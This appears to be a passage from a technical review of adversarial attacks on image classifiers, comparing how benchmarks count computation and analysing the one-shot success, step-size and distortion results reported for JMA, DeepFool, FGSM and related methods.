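In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues allow every attack 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together. An attack that computes one gradient per step can therefore take 1,000 steps. Limiting iterations instead would not make the comparison fair, because some attacks restart several times or tune a weight within what counts as one iteration.

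A wrapper around the network enforces the limit without changing the attacks' code. It counts the passes and records the best adversarial example found so far. Once an attack has used all its allowed passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress.

The limit changes how some attacks work. Most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack take 10,000 steps for each weight by default, so Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search over weights into 2,000 passes. Fixed-budget attacks need a binary search over the perturbation budget instead. The benchmark runs the attack with a starting budget, doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one failure and one success, and then searches between those two budgets. With ten runs, each gets about 200 passes, or 100 gradient steps. Even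 FGSM used about 60 passes on CIFAR-10 networks because the benchmark ran it repeatedly.

Under a limit of 2,000 passes, JMA would do well on a network with few outputs. With 20 labels, the limit is enough for 90 Jacobians and the final search. With 2,000 classes, the first Jacobian alone would exceed the limit, since it takes 2,000 backward passes and one forward pass.

Cinà and colleagues also found that the amount of computation an attack uses depends on its implementation. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool used 255 backward passes in one software library and 1,341 in another. Some versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack and of Croce and Hein's attack use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, although subtracting the logits first would take only one.

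Scionis and colleagues limit each attack to 1,000 passes, or 500 steps, and a whole group of attacks to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes in total. Random restarts and attempts at particular target classes count toward the total. The researchers divide the total by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improves the result most per additional pass. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes because they hardly improve after that.

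A per-image budget still doesn't count work done beforehand. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) tune a minimum-norm attack to each network by running it repeatedly with different settings. The final attack uses one gradient per iteration, and they removed an estimate of the distance to the boundary because it could have required a second backward pass. But the tuning runs also use the network, and an attacker has to repeat them for each new one.

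The table lists what each way of counting includes.

| Way of counting | Unit | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, by Tondi and colleagues | Update or search step | Updates after a miss and six search steps | The last Jacobian, the number of outputs, the least-squares problem |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, by Tondi and colleagues | Update | Updates with the final weight | Updates with all other weights |
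| PGD steps | One forward and one backward pass | Every gradient step in one run | Restarts and runs with other budgets |
| MALT and AutoAttack, by Melamed and colleagues | One pass | Ranking of classes, gradient steps, random search | Savings from stopping early |
| AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues | One pass, up to 2,000 per image | Restarts and searches over weights or budgets | Computation outside the network |
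| Groups of attacks, by Scionis and colleagues | One pass, up to 12,000 per image | All attacks in the group, with restarts and targets | Choosing the group, computation outside the network |
| Running time | One second | All computation during the attack | Differences in hardware and code |

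## How often has one step been enough?

Reported success rates for a single step range from under 10% to nearly 100%. Most of the high figures come from FGSM with a large budget, which makes the step much longer than the shortest one that would work. For the full step, which is aimed exactly at the decision boundary, DeepFool's success rate has been measured directly, but JMA's must be inferred from its average iteration counts.

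### Steps with a generous budget

In the first results, single steps caused very high error rates. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits using FGSM with a budget of 0.25, or 64 gray levels. A linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 got 87.15% wrong with a budget of about a fifth of the pixel values' standard deviation.

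A change of 64 gray levels is clearly visible. The researchers justified it by arguing that each pixel in these images is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. None of the three networks had any defense. A maxout network trained on FGSM examples had an error rate of 17.9% under the same attack.

Large budgets still produce high success rates on undefended networks. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) includes a test of a ResNet-50 that classified 81.48% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 gray levels, reduced its accuracy to 17.09%. The single step therefore caused errors on at least 79% of the images the network had classified correctly.

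The same test also shows that one long step can miss an adversarial example that exists within the budget. PGD, with the same limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel value, took ten steps of 0.01 and reduced the accuracy to 2.00%. For at least 15% of the images, then, an adversarial example existed within the budget and FGSM did not find it. PGD did better because it recomputed the gradient along the way.

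### Steps that aim at the boundary

DeepFool's first step, with its 2% overshoot, is a much stricter test. In the ImageNet tests by Szymkowiak and colleagues, it changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. The steps typically measured about a tenth of a gray level, over 200 times shorter than the FGSM step on the ResNet-50.

Tondi and colleagues write that JMA finds an adversarial image in one shot in a considerable number of cases. We might expect it to do worse, because it has to reach a particular target with no overshoot.

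### What JMA's averages imply

For each test, Tondi and colleagues chose 200 images at random, in most cases from those the network classified correctly. They gave each image a random target label different from its true one. They report the success rate and, for the successful attacks, the average number of iterations, but not the share that succeeded on the first attempt.

The average still limits that share. Subtracting the six search steps from the average count gives the average number of updates, μ. Every attack that missed at first needed at least one update, so the share of such attacks is at most μ, and at least 1 − μ of the successful attacks were one-shot.

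On CIFAR-10 with ECOC, for example, the average count was 6.10 with the largest step size. All 200 attacks succeeded, and together they needed about 20 updates. Each attack whose first step missed needed at least one update, so at most about 20 missed, and at least about 180 of the 200, or 90%, were one-shot.

The table shows the result of this calculation for the largest step size in each of nine tests. In the four VOC2012 tests, the target was a combination of labels from the training set. On InceptionV3, reaching that target required changing about two labels on average.

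| Network and data | Success rate | Reported count | Average updates, μ | One-shot share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOC, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.10 | 0.10 | at least 90% |
| InceptionV3, VOC2012 | 100% | 6.42 | 0.42 | at least 58% |
| ViT-B/16, VOC2012 | 100% | 8.48 | 2.48 | no bound |
| ECOC, handwritten digits | 100% | 8.69 | 2.69 | no bound |
| CLIP with a small classifier, VOC2012 | 100% | 11.07 | 5.07 | no bound |
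| ResNet-50, VOC2012 | 100% | 11.84 | 5.84 | no bound |
| ViT-B/16, 2,000 ImageNet classes | 100% | 12.11 | 6.11 | no bound |
| One-hot, traffic signs | 98% | 16.20 | 10.20 | no bound |
| ECOC, traffic signs | 99% | 25.30 | 19.30 | no bound |

The calculation gives no bound when μ is 1 or more, but one-shot success may still have been common. The ResNet-50 attacks needed 1,168 updates in total. Each attack could make up to 199, so as few as six difficult images could account for all of them, or every image may have needed about six updates.

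### Does the step size matter?

These figures are hard to read as success rates for the full step. In the printed algorithm, JMA tries the full step first, and ε sets only the length of the shorter step it takes if that fails, so the share of one-shot successes should be the same for every ε.

In a footnote, however, Tondi and colleagues write that even when a one-shot attack is possible, a perturbation applied with a small ε may fail to produce an adversarial image, so the attack needs more iterations. This would make sense if the length of the first step depended on ε. The journal version of the paper, *JMA: A General Algorithm to Craft Nearly Optimal Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2025), has the same algorithm and footnote.

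The CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. With ε = 0.5, at most 20 images missed. If the researchers used the same images and targets throughout, the same 20 or fewer must have missed with ε = 0.05. But the average count with ε = 0.05 was 14.78, or 1,756 updates in total, so those images would have needed about 88 updates each. They needed about one each with ε = 0.5, so we would expect about ten with ε = 0.05, because ten moves of 0.05 cover the same distance as one move of 0.5.

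One of the CIFAR-10 Jacobian counts may be wrong, because the counts and running times don't increase in proportion. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 added 0.78 Jacobians and 0.72 seconds per image. Reducing it again to 0.05 added 7.9 Jacobians but only 1.2 seconds.

The InceptionV3 counts look more reliable, because a fixed time of 5.3 seconds plus 0.82 seconds per Jacobian matches the running times for all four step sizes to within about 0.2 seconds. These counts also suggest the footnote may be right.

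| Step size ε | Average updates | Distance covered by the updates | Distance if the first attempt is also a move of length ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23.94 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 11.50 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.42 |

Suppose the printed algorithm is right, and an image that misses has to travel a certain distance in a straight line before the full step works. The attack makes a whole number of moves, so it travels at least that far, and larger moves can only make it overshoot. The third column should therefore stay the same or rise as ε grows, but it falls by almost two thirds. If the first attempt is also a move of length ε, the total distance is nearly constant, and rounding up to whole moves would explain the small rise at ε = 1.

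This is not proof, because an attack that makes many small moves may follow a winding path, and Tondi and colleagues suggest that larger moves help by carrying the image away from a region where the linear approximation is poor. The CIFAR-10 counts do not fit the footnote well either, since the same calculation gives distances of 0.49, 0.19 and 0.55 for the three step sizes. Checking how Tondi and colleagues' public code makes the first attempt would settle the matter.

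The distortion on InceptionV3 also changes more than the printed algorithm would suggest. At least 58% of the images reach their target with the first full step, and these should end up with the same perturbation for every ε. Yet the average distortion rose from 0.38 gray levels with ε = 0.05 to 1.46 with ε = 1. If these are averages of mean squares, the remaining images must have averaged at least 2.2 gray levels with ε = 1. A single move of length 1 changes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels by less than 0.7 gray levels, and a larger image by even less. The footnote does not fully explain the increase, because the final binary search should remove most of any overshoot.

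The bounds of 90% and 58% hold under either reading, because in both cases a count of 6 means the first attempt worked and used a single Jacobian. But if the footnote is right, that attempt was a step whose length the researchers set, so we cannot tell from the results how often the full step would have worked.

### Upper limits

If the printed algorithm is right, every attack on an image starts with the same full step, whatever the value of ε. An image that JMA could not attack with a small ε therefore cannot have been a one-shot success with a larger one. This sets an upper limit on the one-shot share, and the number of updates lowers it further. With ε = 0.05, the attacks on InceptionV3 needed 4,788 updates in total, and no image can have needed more than 199. The first step must therefore have failed on at least 25 of the 200 images, which puts the one-shot share between 58% and 87.5%.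 The same argument gives 90% to 95.5% for CIFAR-10.

The upper limits on the one-shot share are much lower for harder targets. When Tondi and colleagues chose five of the 20 VOC2012 labels at random and asked JMA to change them, it succeeded on 49% of the images with ε = 0.05, but it took so many updates that one step can have been enough for fewer than a fifth of all the images. With ten labels to change, the success rate was 1% and the successful attacks averaged 155 updates, so none of them can have been one-shot. Even with one-hot encoding, the one-shot share on traffic signs was at most about 31%, based on the results with the smallest step size.

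If the footnote is right, these limits no longer apply, because a small ε could have prevented a first attempt from working. But changing ten labels was still difficult with ε = 0.5. At that setting, JMA succeeded on 88% of the images, with an average of 239 updates and at most 499 allowed. Given that average and maximum, at least 48% of the successful attacks must have needed more than one attempt, so the first attempt worked on fewer than half of the images.

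### Success beyond the linear range

In the two tests with a lower bound, the average perturbation was 3.1 gray levels on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on InceptionV3. (The paper's "MSE" values match the decibel distortions in an earlier version only if they are true mean squares.) Even the smallest average on InceptionV3, 0.38 gray levels, is well above most of the distances at which Szymkowiak and colleagues found trained encoders departing from their linear prediction. They did not test either of these networks, but the prediction would probably be inaccurate over such distances.

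A step can succeed even when its linear prediction is poor, as it did on the earlier steepening curve, so the low iteration counts do not confirm that the networks behave linearly near the image, although Tondi and colleagues regard them as confirmation. When an attack must change several outputs, a step can also fail despite a good prediction. Suppose the attacker needs two outputs to rise by at least 1 each, and the full step is predicted to raise both by exactly 1. If they actually rise by 1.5 and 3, the prediction is off by 50% and 200%, but the attack succeeds. If they rise by 0.99 and 1.01, the prediction is almost perfect, but the attack fails. Szymkowiak and colleagues likewise warn that the success of a method that uses the Jacobian is no evidence that its linear prediction was valid.

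A high one-shot rate shows which way the linear prediction from the Jacobian tends to err. With about two labels to change, the full step can have a predicted result that puts two outputs exactly on their thresholds. If errors were equally likely to help or hurt, only about a quarter of such steps would succeed. If the attack used the full step, a rate of at least 58% means that the outputs usually changed by more than predicted.

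The opposite happened with DeepFool on ImageNet, where the typical response was 66% to 94% of the predicted change. JMA's step is also a weighted sum of output gradients, and encoders tend to respond less than predicted along their most sensitive directions. The networks that Tondi and colleagues attacked may differ in this respect. Melamed and colleagues, for example, found that the linear approximation predicted the outputs of their robust classifiers well, even for adversarial steps.

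Alternatively, the first step may have been longer than the full step, as the footnote implies. With ε = 0.05, the average perturbation on InceptionV3 had a Euclidean length of about 0.6 to 0.8, assuming images of 224 to 299 pixels on each side. A first step of length 1 would be 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, enough to reach the target even if the outputs changed by only about two thirds of the predicted amount. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 less well, since the average perturbation there was about 0.6 and the largest step only 0.5.

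JMA's final binary search could show which explanation is right. If the outputs respond more strongly than predicted, the search will find that a shorter step is enough, and the ratio of the two lengths will measure the error. Tondi and colleagues report only the final length, so their results do not show how much of the full step the attack needed.

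## What is done when the first step misses?

After a miss, the attacker can compare the outputs predicted from the Jacobian with the network's actual outputs. The difference shows what went wrong, and the remedy depends on the error. Most attacks skip this diagnosis and simply move the image, compute new derivatives and solve the linear problem again.

### Ways to miss

In the simplest kind of miss, the outputs change in the right direction but not by enough. This is typical of DeepFool's first step on ImageNet. A longer step in the same direction may then work, and it requires no new derivatives.

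If the gradient changes direction along the way, a longer step may not help, because a different direction now changes the outputs faster. The attacker has to recompute the gradient to find that direction.

Saturation can make a step fail even when it changes the logits exactly as predicted. An ECOC network squeezes each logit into the range from −1 to 1, usually with the hyperbolic tangent, before comparing the outputs with the codewords, while JMA works with the logits themselves. Suppose the codewords of the true class and the target differ in three positions, where positive logits favor the target, and all three logits start at −1. Raising the first to 2 brings their sum to zero, which is a tie in the logits. But the hyperbolic tangent turns them into 0.96, −0.76 and −0.76, so the true class still wins. Raising the first logit further cannot change this, because its output never exceeds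 1.

A Jacobian without full rank may leave the attacker with no usable step at all, as in some of JMA's long runs.

Finally, clipping to valid pixel values can remove part of the step, and repeating the calculation makes up for this only slowly. In the earlier example, the input is (0.4, 0.9), the gradient is (3, 4) and the score is −2. The clipped step raises the score to −0.88 and leaves the second input value at its maximum of 1. Most of the next step's effect would come from increasing that value further, but clipping removes that part. Each further round therefore closes only 36% of the remaining gap to zero, and after ten more rounds the score is still about −0.01. Because the classifier in this example is linear, a method that accounts for the pixel limits, like Croce and Hein's, reaches the boundary in one step.

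### JMA's loop

JMA responds to every miss in the same way. Each round of its main loop has four stages:

1. Compute the outputs and the Jacobian at the current image, and solve for the full step δ*.
2. Add δ* to the image, clip the result and check the decision.
3. If the decision is the target, start the final binary search.
4. Otherwise, take δ* away again, move the image a distance ε in the direction of δ*, and go back to the first stage.

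When a step fails, the attack keeps only its direction and moves the image a short distance that way. Tondi and colleagues kept the move short so that the image stays where the linear approximation is still reasonable. The attack stops after a set number of rounds, usually 200, or after an hour.

On the flattening curve from the one-variable example, −2 + t − 0.1t², with ε = 0.5, the first full step reaches t = 2, where the score is −0.4. JMA goes back to 0 and moves to 0.5. The next full step reaches 2.19 and also falls short. Every full step on this curve falls short, because the tangent to a flattening curve lies above the curve. JMA succeeds only after six short moves have carried the image to t = 3, past the crossing at 2.76. When JMA solves for the seventh full step, the image already has the target decision, so that step has length zero.

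The paper describes its final binary search in two ways, and the difference matters in this case. In the text, the search runs between the successful image and the original. In the printed algorithm, it runs from the successful image back only to the start of the last full step. The two versions agree when the first step succeeds, apart from the effects of clipping. On the flattening curve, the last full step has zero length, so the printed search leaves the result at t = 3, while a search back to the original would end close to 2.76. Longer moves can end further past the boundary, so the printed version may be one reason why JMA's distortion tends to rise with ε.

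The printed algorithm also clips the image before subtracting the failed step. In the example with input (0.4, 0.9), the full step is (0.24, 0.32), and clipping changes the result from (0.64, 1.22) to (0.64, 1). Subtracting the full step then gives (0.4, 0.68) instead of the original input. A move of length 0.1 from there leads to (0.46, 0.76), where the score is −2.38, lower than at the start. From the original input, the same move would have raised the score to −1.5. Saving the image before trying the full step avoids the problem.

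### Keeping the step

DeepFool keeps each step and adds the next to it. On the flattening curve, it moves to 2, then 2.667, then 2.762, so the remaining distance to the crossing falls from 0.76 to 0.10 to 0.002. This is the usual pattern of Newton's method, in which each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. The steps approach the crossing without passing it, but three are enough with DeepFool's 2% overshoot, whereas JMA with ε = 0.5 needs seven Jacobians.

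JMA moves in the same direction as Newton's method but fixes the length of the move in advance. Most methods that shorten Newton's step, called damped methods, choose the length by checking progress. For example, they might halve the step until the gap shrinks. Such a method would keep a full step that closed 80% of the gap, but JMA would discard that progress.

With a fixed step length, one bad derivative cannot move the image far. The more strongly flattening curve, −2 + t − 0.15t², peaks just below zero. On this curve, DeepFool's first two steps lead to 2 and then 3.5, slightly past the peak, where the slope is only −0.05. Dividing the gap by this small slope gives a step of −6.75, which sends the image back past its starting point to −3.25. JMA with ε = 0.5 would move back and forth between 3 and 3.5 until it ran out of rounds. Neither attack can succeed in this direction, but with more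 dimensions, an attack that stays nearby may still find another way across the boundary.

### Measuring from the original image

In both methods, each step after the first is the shortest from the current image, but the attacker wants the smallest total perturbation from the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find it.

The fast adaptive boundary attack of Croce and Hein repeats the linear step. In each round it finds two points on the linearized boundary, the one nearest to the current image and the one nearest to the original. The next image is a weighted average of the two. With a single input value, the linearized boundary is a single point, so the two coincide and the method reduces to Newton's, but with more input values they usually differ.

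To see the difference, suppose an attacker can change two input values by u and v, and the score is

f(u, v) = −2 + u + uv/2 − u²/8.

At the original image, (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0) and the full step is (2, 0). After this step, the score is −0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 1). The table shows where each attack first succeeds, ignoring pixel limits and the small overshoots that both DeepFool and Croce and Hein's attack add.

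| Attack | After the first miss | Total perturbation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Keeps (2, 0) and adds (0.2, 0.4) | (2.2, 0.4) | 2.24 |
| JMA, ε = 0.5 | Moves to (0.5, 0), adds (1.62, 0.46) and searches back | (2.07, 0.45) | 2.12 |
| Croce and Hein's attack | Averages (2.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 1.2), with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | (2.04, 0.48) | 2.10 |
| Nearest point on the boundary | | (1.52, 1.01) | 1.83 |

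At the boundary point nearest the original input, the perturbation is parallel to the gradient. Otherwise the attacker could move along the boundary and get closer to the original. DeepFool's perturbation mostly changes the first value because that was the best choice at the starting point, even though the second value matters more at the point it reaches.

The point on the linearized boundary nearest to the original is (0.6, 1.2). It is only 1.34 away, but the true score there is −1.09, because the approximation uses the derivatives at (2, 0) and is poor so far from that point. Croce and Hein therefore give this point a weight equal to the current image's distance from the linearized boundary divided by the sum of the current image's and the original's distances from it. This ratio is 0.25 here, but they cap the weight at 0.1 for small images and 0.05 for ImageNet photographs.

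After each success, their attack moves the image 10% of the way back to the original and continues. Two more rounds in the example reduce the perturbation from 2.10 to 1.96 and then 1.90. The attack follows the boundary toward the point nearest the original, whereas DeepFool stops at the first success.

JMA could adopt the same idea at little cost. Write p for the perturbation so far and z = p + δ for the total. The condition on the next step, AJδ ≤ b, is the same as

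AJz ≤ b + AJp.

Replacing b with b + AJp in the non-negative least-squares problem gives the smallest total perturbation according to the current Jacobian. In the example, with a final search back to the original, this change would shorten JMA's perturbation from 2.12 to 2.01.

Croce and Hein compared their attack with DeepFool on six networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with five Euclidean budgets each. On average, DeepFool left 56.1% of the images correctly classified, and their attack left 36.4%. In one case, the figure for DeepFool was 91.4 percentage points higher than for the best attack. Part of the gain comes from ten random restarts, which DeepFool does not have. But on one robust digit network, averaging the two points improved the results even without restarts or the moves back to the original.

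*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar attack, which first reaches the boundary quickly and then reduces the distortion while staying on the boundary.

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each piece of its input space, so an attacker can remove the linearization error. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, start from a known adversarial example and pick random points near it. For each point, they find the smallest perturbation of the original image that changes the decision and ends in the same linear piece as that point. If it is smaller than the best perturbation so far, they continue from the new adversarial example. After 400 or 500 pieces, the result was usually at least as good as the best from three standard attacks, including DeepFool. On some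 robust networks, those attacks greatly overestimated the distance to the decision boundary.

### When the gradient misleads

Computing new gradients helps only if they are useful for finding an adversarial example. Under gradient masking, the gradient at an input misleads the attacker even though adversarial examples lie nearby.

The gradient of the softmax loss vanishes when the logits are very large, which can mislead an attack. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with this problem, using perturbations of up to 8 gray levels. PGD with the softmax loss overestimated the network's robustness, leaving its accuracy at 90.2%, and more iterations would not have helped. Dividing all the logits by a million, which leaves every decision unchanged, lowered the accuracy under the same attack to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with larger steps. Their own attack, which does not depend on the scale of the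 logits, lowered it to 0.3% without any rescaling.

A large gradient can also point the wrong way. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 network trained on one-step adversarial examples. Its gradient at test images was larger on average than that of an ordinarily trained Inception v3 (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the loss was not flat. But the loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient there poorly predicted the loss further away.

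### A random first step

As a simple remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed moving the image a short way at random before computing the gradient. With a budget of B, their attack first moves every pixel value up or down by B/2 at random. It then computes the gradient at the new image and moves every value by another B/2 according to the gradient's sign. The attack still needs only one gradient, so it takes about as much computation as FGSM.

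In a linear network, the random step would weaken the attack. A pixel value changes by the full B if its random move matches the gradient's sign, and otherwise returns to its original value. On average, half the values end up unchanged, so the loss rises only half as much as with FGSM. Any improvement over FGSM must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues compared this attack with a variant of FGSM that steps toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. The budget was about 16 gray levels, and any wrong label counted as an error. The table gives the error rates.

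| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step examples | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on one-step examples | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The Inception v3 trained on one-step examples misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images, and the single gradient step hardly raised that rate. The random step raised it by another 38 points. For this network, a random direction was a better first step than the gradient, as the last two columns show.

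The gain over plain FGSM was measured on handwritten digits and was less consistent. The change in error rate ranged from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 5.0 for five ordinarily trained networks, and from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 36.3 for the same five designs trained on FGSM examples.

Because the random step also helped against ordinary ImageNet networks, Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the loss is generally less smooth near the data. The random step may also help because it leaves half the pixel values unchanged. This makes the final perturbation about 29% shorter in Euclidean length than FGSM's, and a long step along one gradient can overshoot when the loss is curved. One could test this by computing the gradient sign at the original image and applying it to a random half of the pixel values. If this raised the error rate as much as the random step does, the gain would come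 from the shorter perturbation rather than a better gradient.

### Does a longer move reach a more linear region?

Tondi and colleagues write that when the linear approximation fails at the original image, it is often better to run JMA with a "not-too-small" ε, because the network may be closer to linear further from that image. As evidence, they cite their tables, in which a larger ε usually goes with fewer iterations and often with more successes.

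Longer steps could also help simply because they cover the necessary distance in fewer updates, whether or not the network becomes more linear. With a limit of 200 rounds, an attack with a small ε covers less distance before it stops, which would lower its success rate.

Third, a long move may act as an overshoot. The length of JMA's move does not depend on that of the full step, so with ε = 1 the move can go well past the point where the full step failed. On the flattening curve, a single move of 3 would cross the boundary right after the first miss.

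The results for ResNet-50 on VOC2012 fit none of these explanations well. JMA succeeded on every image with both the smallest and the largest ε. With ε = 0.05, it needed an average of 26.5 updates, which add up to a distance of 1.3. If the same distance were enough with ε = 1, the average would be at most 2.3 updates, even after rounding up to whole updates, but it was 5.8. The attack had to travel over four times as far with the larger ε, rather than reaching a more linear region sooner. The classifier built on CLIP shows a similar pattern, with the distance rising from 1.1 to 5.1.

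On InceptionV3, the distance fell as ε grew, as we would expect from the claim about a more linear region. But it is unclear how JMA makes its first attempt, and the method it uses could also explain the result.

*On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) presents independent evidence that networks are more linear at attacked points. Zhou and Patel took six steps from an image with an iterative version of FGSM and computed the gradient of each logit at the starting image and after each step. For each logit, they measured how closely these gradients agreed in direction, and they kept the result for the logit with the highest average agreement. The agreement was higher when the starting image was already an adversarial example, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. A simple detector based on this measure recognized 79% to 98% of images that the iterative attack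 had changed by up to 16 gray levels, with false alarms on at most 1.4% of unaltered images.

This result probably doesn't carry over to JMA. The detector found only 1% to 2.5% of the examples made by the Carlini–Wagner attack or by Croce and Hein's, about the same as its false alarm rate. JMA is more like these attacks than like iterative FGSM, because it uses logits rather than the softmax loss. The low detection rates don't show that networks are less linear at such examples, because Zhou and Patel designed their six steps to continue an attack like iterative FGSM, and their measure responds mainly to attacks of that kind. Distance is another reason for doubt, since JMA's longest moves change an ImageNet-sized image by less than 0.7 gray levels, and even at 2 gray levels the detector recognized at most about 4% of the altered images.

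Melamed and colleagues found that their robust classifiers were almost linear close to the data, which is evidence against a general rule that networks become more linear further away. Networks not trained for robustness may behave differently.

Tondi and colleagues could settle the matter by measuring linearity along JMA's path. At each point, they could take a step δ of fixed length in the direction of the full step and compute

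‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − Jδ‖ / ‖Jδ‖,

the relative error of the linear prediction. JMA already computes J and f(x), so the measurement takes just one more forward pass per point. If the claim is right, the error should fall as the image moves away from the original.

The length of δ has to stay the same, because the full step gets shorter as the image approaches the boundary, and shorter steps have smaller errors even if the network has not become more linear. On the flattening curve, the relative error of the full step falls from 20% at t = 0 to 11% at t = 2. The error for a step of 0.5 rises from 5% to 8%, so the curve has become less linear over a fixed distance even though the full step has become more accurate.

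The experiment should also include random moves of the same length ε. A random move takes the image away from the original without bringing it much closer to the target. If it reduces the error as much as a move along δ*, the attacker benefits from leaving the original's immediate surroundings, as Tramèr and colleagues suggest. If neither kind of move reduces the error, a larger ε must help in some other way, such as covering more distance per update or overshooting.

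## How do success rate and distortion trade against each other?

In JMA, the attacker controls this trade-off mainly through ε, the length of the short step taken after a full step misses. A larger ε usually lets the attack succeed on more images in fewer iterations, but with larger perturbations. It is hard to tell how much larger from the results of Tondi and colleagues, partly because their distortion formula does not match their numbers.

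### A unit check

The usual mean square error (MSE) is the average of the squared pixel differences, as in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026):

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ²) / m = ‖δ‖₂² / m.

The formula that Tondi and colleagues print is the square root of the mean square, but their CIFAR-10 results indicate that they calculated the mean square itself. A CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072 values, and with ε = 0.05 the reported distortion is 0.00011. By the printed formula, a typical perturbation would have a Euclidean length of 0.00011 × √3,072 = 0.006, about an eighth of a single move of 0.05. It would change the pixels by 0.03 gray levels, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would erase it. If 0.00011 is the mean square, the length is √(0.00011 × 3,072) = 0.58, which is plausible for step sizes of 0.05 to 0.5.

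The reported values are therefore almost certainly true mean squares, and the gray levels in the tables below are based on that assumption. Because MSE is a squared measure, an elevenfold rise in it makes the perturbation only 3.3 times as long.

### Results for different step sizes

The table shows two one-hot tests from Tondi and colleagues. The iteration counts include the six steps of the final binary search.

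| Test | ε | Success rate | MSE, in millionths | Gray levels | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.05 | 81% | 160 | 3.2 | 50.65 | 7.4 |
| | 0.1 | 88% | 210 | 3.7 | 38.00 | 5.7 |
| | 0.2 | 94% | 260 | 4.1 | 29.63 | 4.4 |
| | 0.6 | 98% | 430 | 5.3 | 16.20 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, 2,000 classes | 0.1 | 99% | 3.8 | 0.50 | 26.59 | 446 |
| | 0.2 | 100% | 6.2 | 0.63 | 19.17 | 297 |
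| | 0.6 | 100% | 21 | 1.17 | 13.59 | 179 |
| | 1 | 100% | 42 | 1.65 | 12.11 | 160 |

On traffic signs, a larger ε raised the success rate noticeably. On ImageNet, the smallest ε already worked on 99% of the images, so larger values mainly saved time. The extra distortion may not matter to someone who only wants an adversarial image quickly, since a change of 1.65 gray levels is still very hard to see. But it makes the result a poor estimate of the image's distance to the decision boundary, because the estimate is 3.3 times too large.

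An attack that takes small steps can run out of rounds before it succeeds. This probably explains why JMA with ε = 0.05 on InceptionV3 succeeded only 49% of the time when it had five labels to change and 1% when it had ten. The best setting raised the five-label rate to 95%, and ε = 0.5 with a limit of 500 rounds raised the ten-label rate to 88%.

Changing all twenty labels was harder still. With a limit of 500 rounds, JMA failed on every image at every step size. With ε = 0.5, the success rate was 3% with up to 1,000 rounds and 26% with up to 2,000, at an average of 28 minutes per successful image. The share of labels changed rose more steadily, from 33% with 500 rounds to 51% and then 68%, so JMA was changing some labels on many images without changing all twenty.

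The successful twenty-label perturbations measured about 8.6 gray levels, which is a Euclidean length of about 13 for a 224 by 224 pixel color image. An attack with ε = 0.05 and 200 rounds can move the image less than 10 even in a straight line, so the last full step would have to cover the remaining distance.

### Is the distortion "similar"?

Tondi and colleagues conclude that a larger ε can give a high success rate with fewer iterations and "a similar distortion". The next table compares the smallest and largest ε in each of their nine main tests.

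| Test | ε | Success rate | Gray levels | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, VOC2012 | 0.05 to 1 | 99% to 100% | 1.7 to 1.7 | 1.0 times |
| ECOC, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 100% to 100% | 2.7 to 3.1 | 1.2 times |
| ECOC, traffic signs | 0.05 to 0.2 | 93% to 99% | 2.8 to 3.6 | 1.3 times |
| ECOC, handwritten digits | 0.05 to 1 | 95% to 100% | 16 to 25 | 1.5 times |
| One-hot, traffic signs | 0.05 to 0.6 | 81% to 98% | 3.2 to 5.3 | 1.6 times |
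| ViT-B/16, 2,000 ImageNet classes | 0.1 to 1 | 99% to 100% | 0.50 to 1.65 | 3.3 times |
| ResNet-50, VOC2012 | 0.05 to 1 | 100% to 100% | 0.46 to 1.61 | 3.5 times |
| InceptionV3, VOC2012 | 0.05 to 1 | 100% to 100% | 0.38 to 1.46 | 3.9 times |
| CLIP with a small classifier, VOC2012 | 0.05 to 1 | 100% to 100% | 0.32 to 1.51 | 4.7 times |

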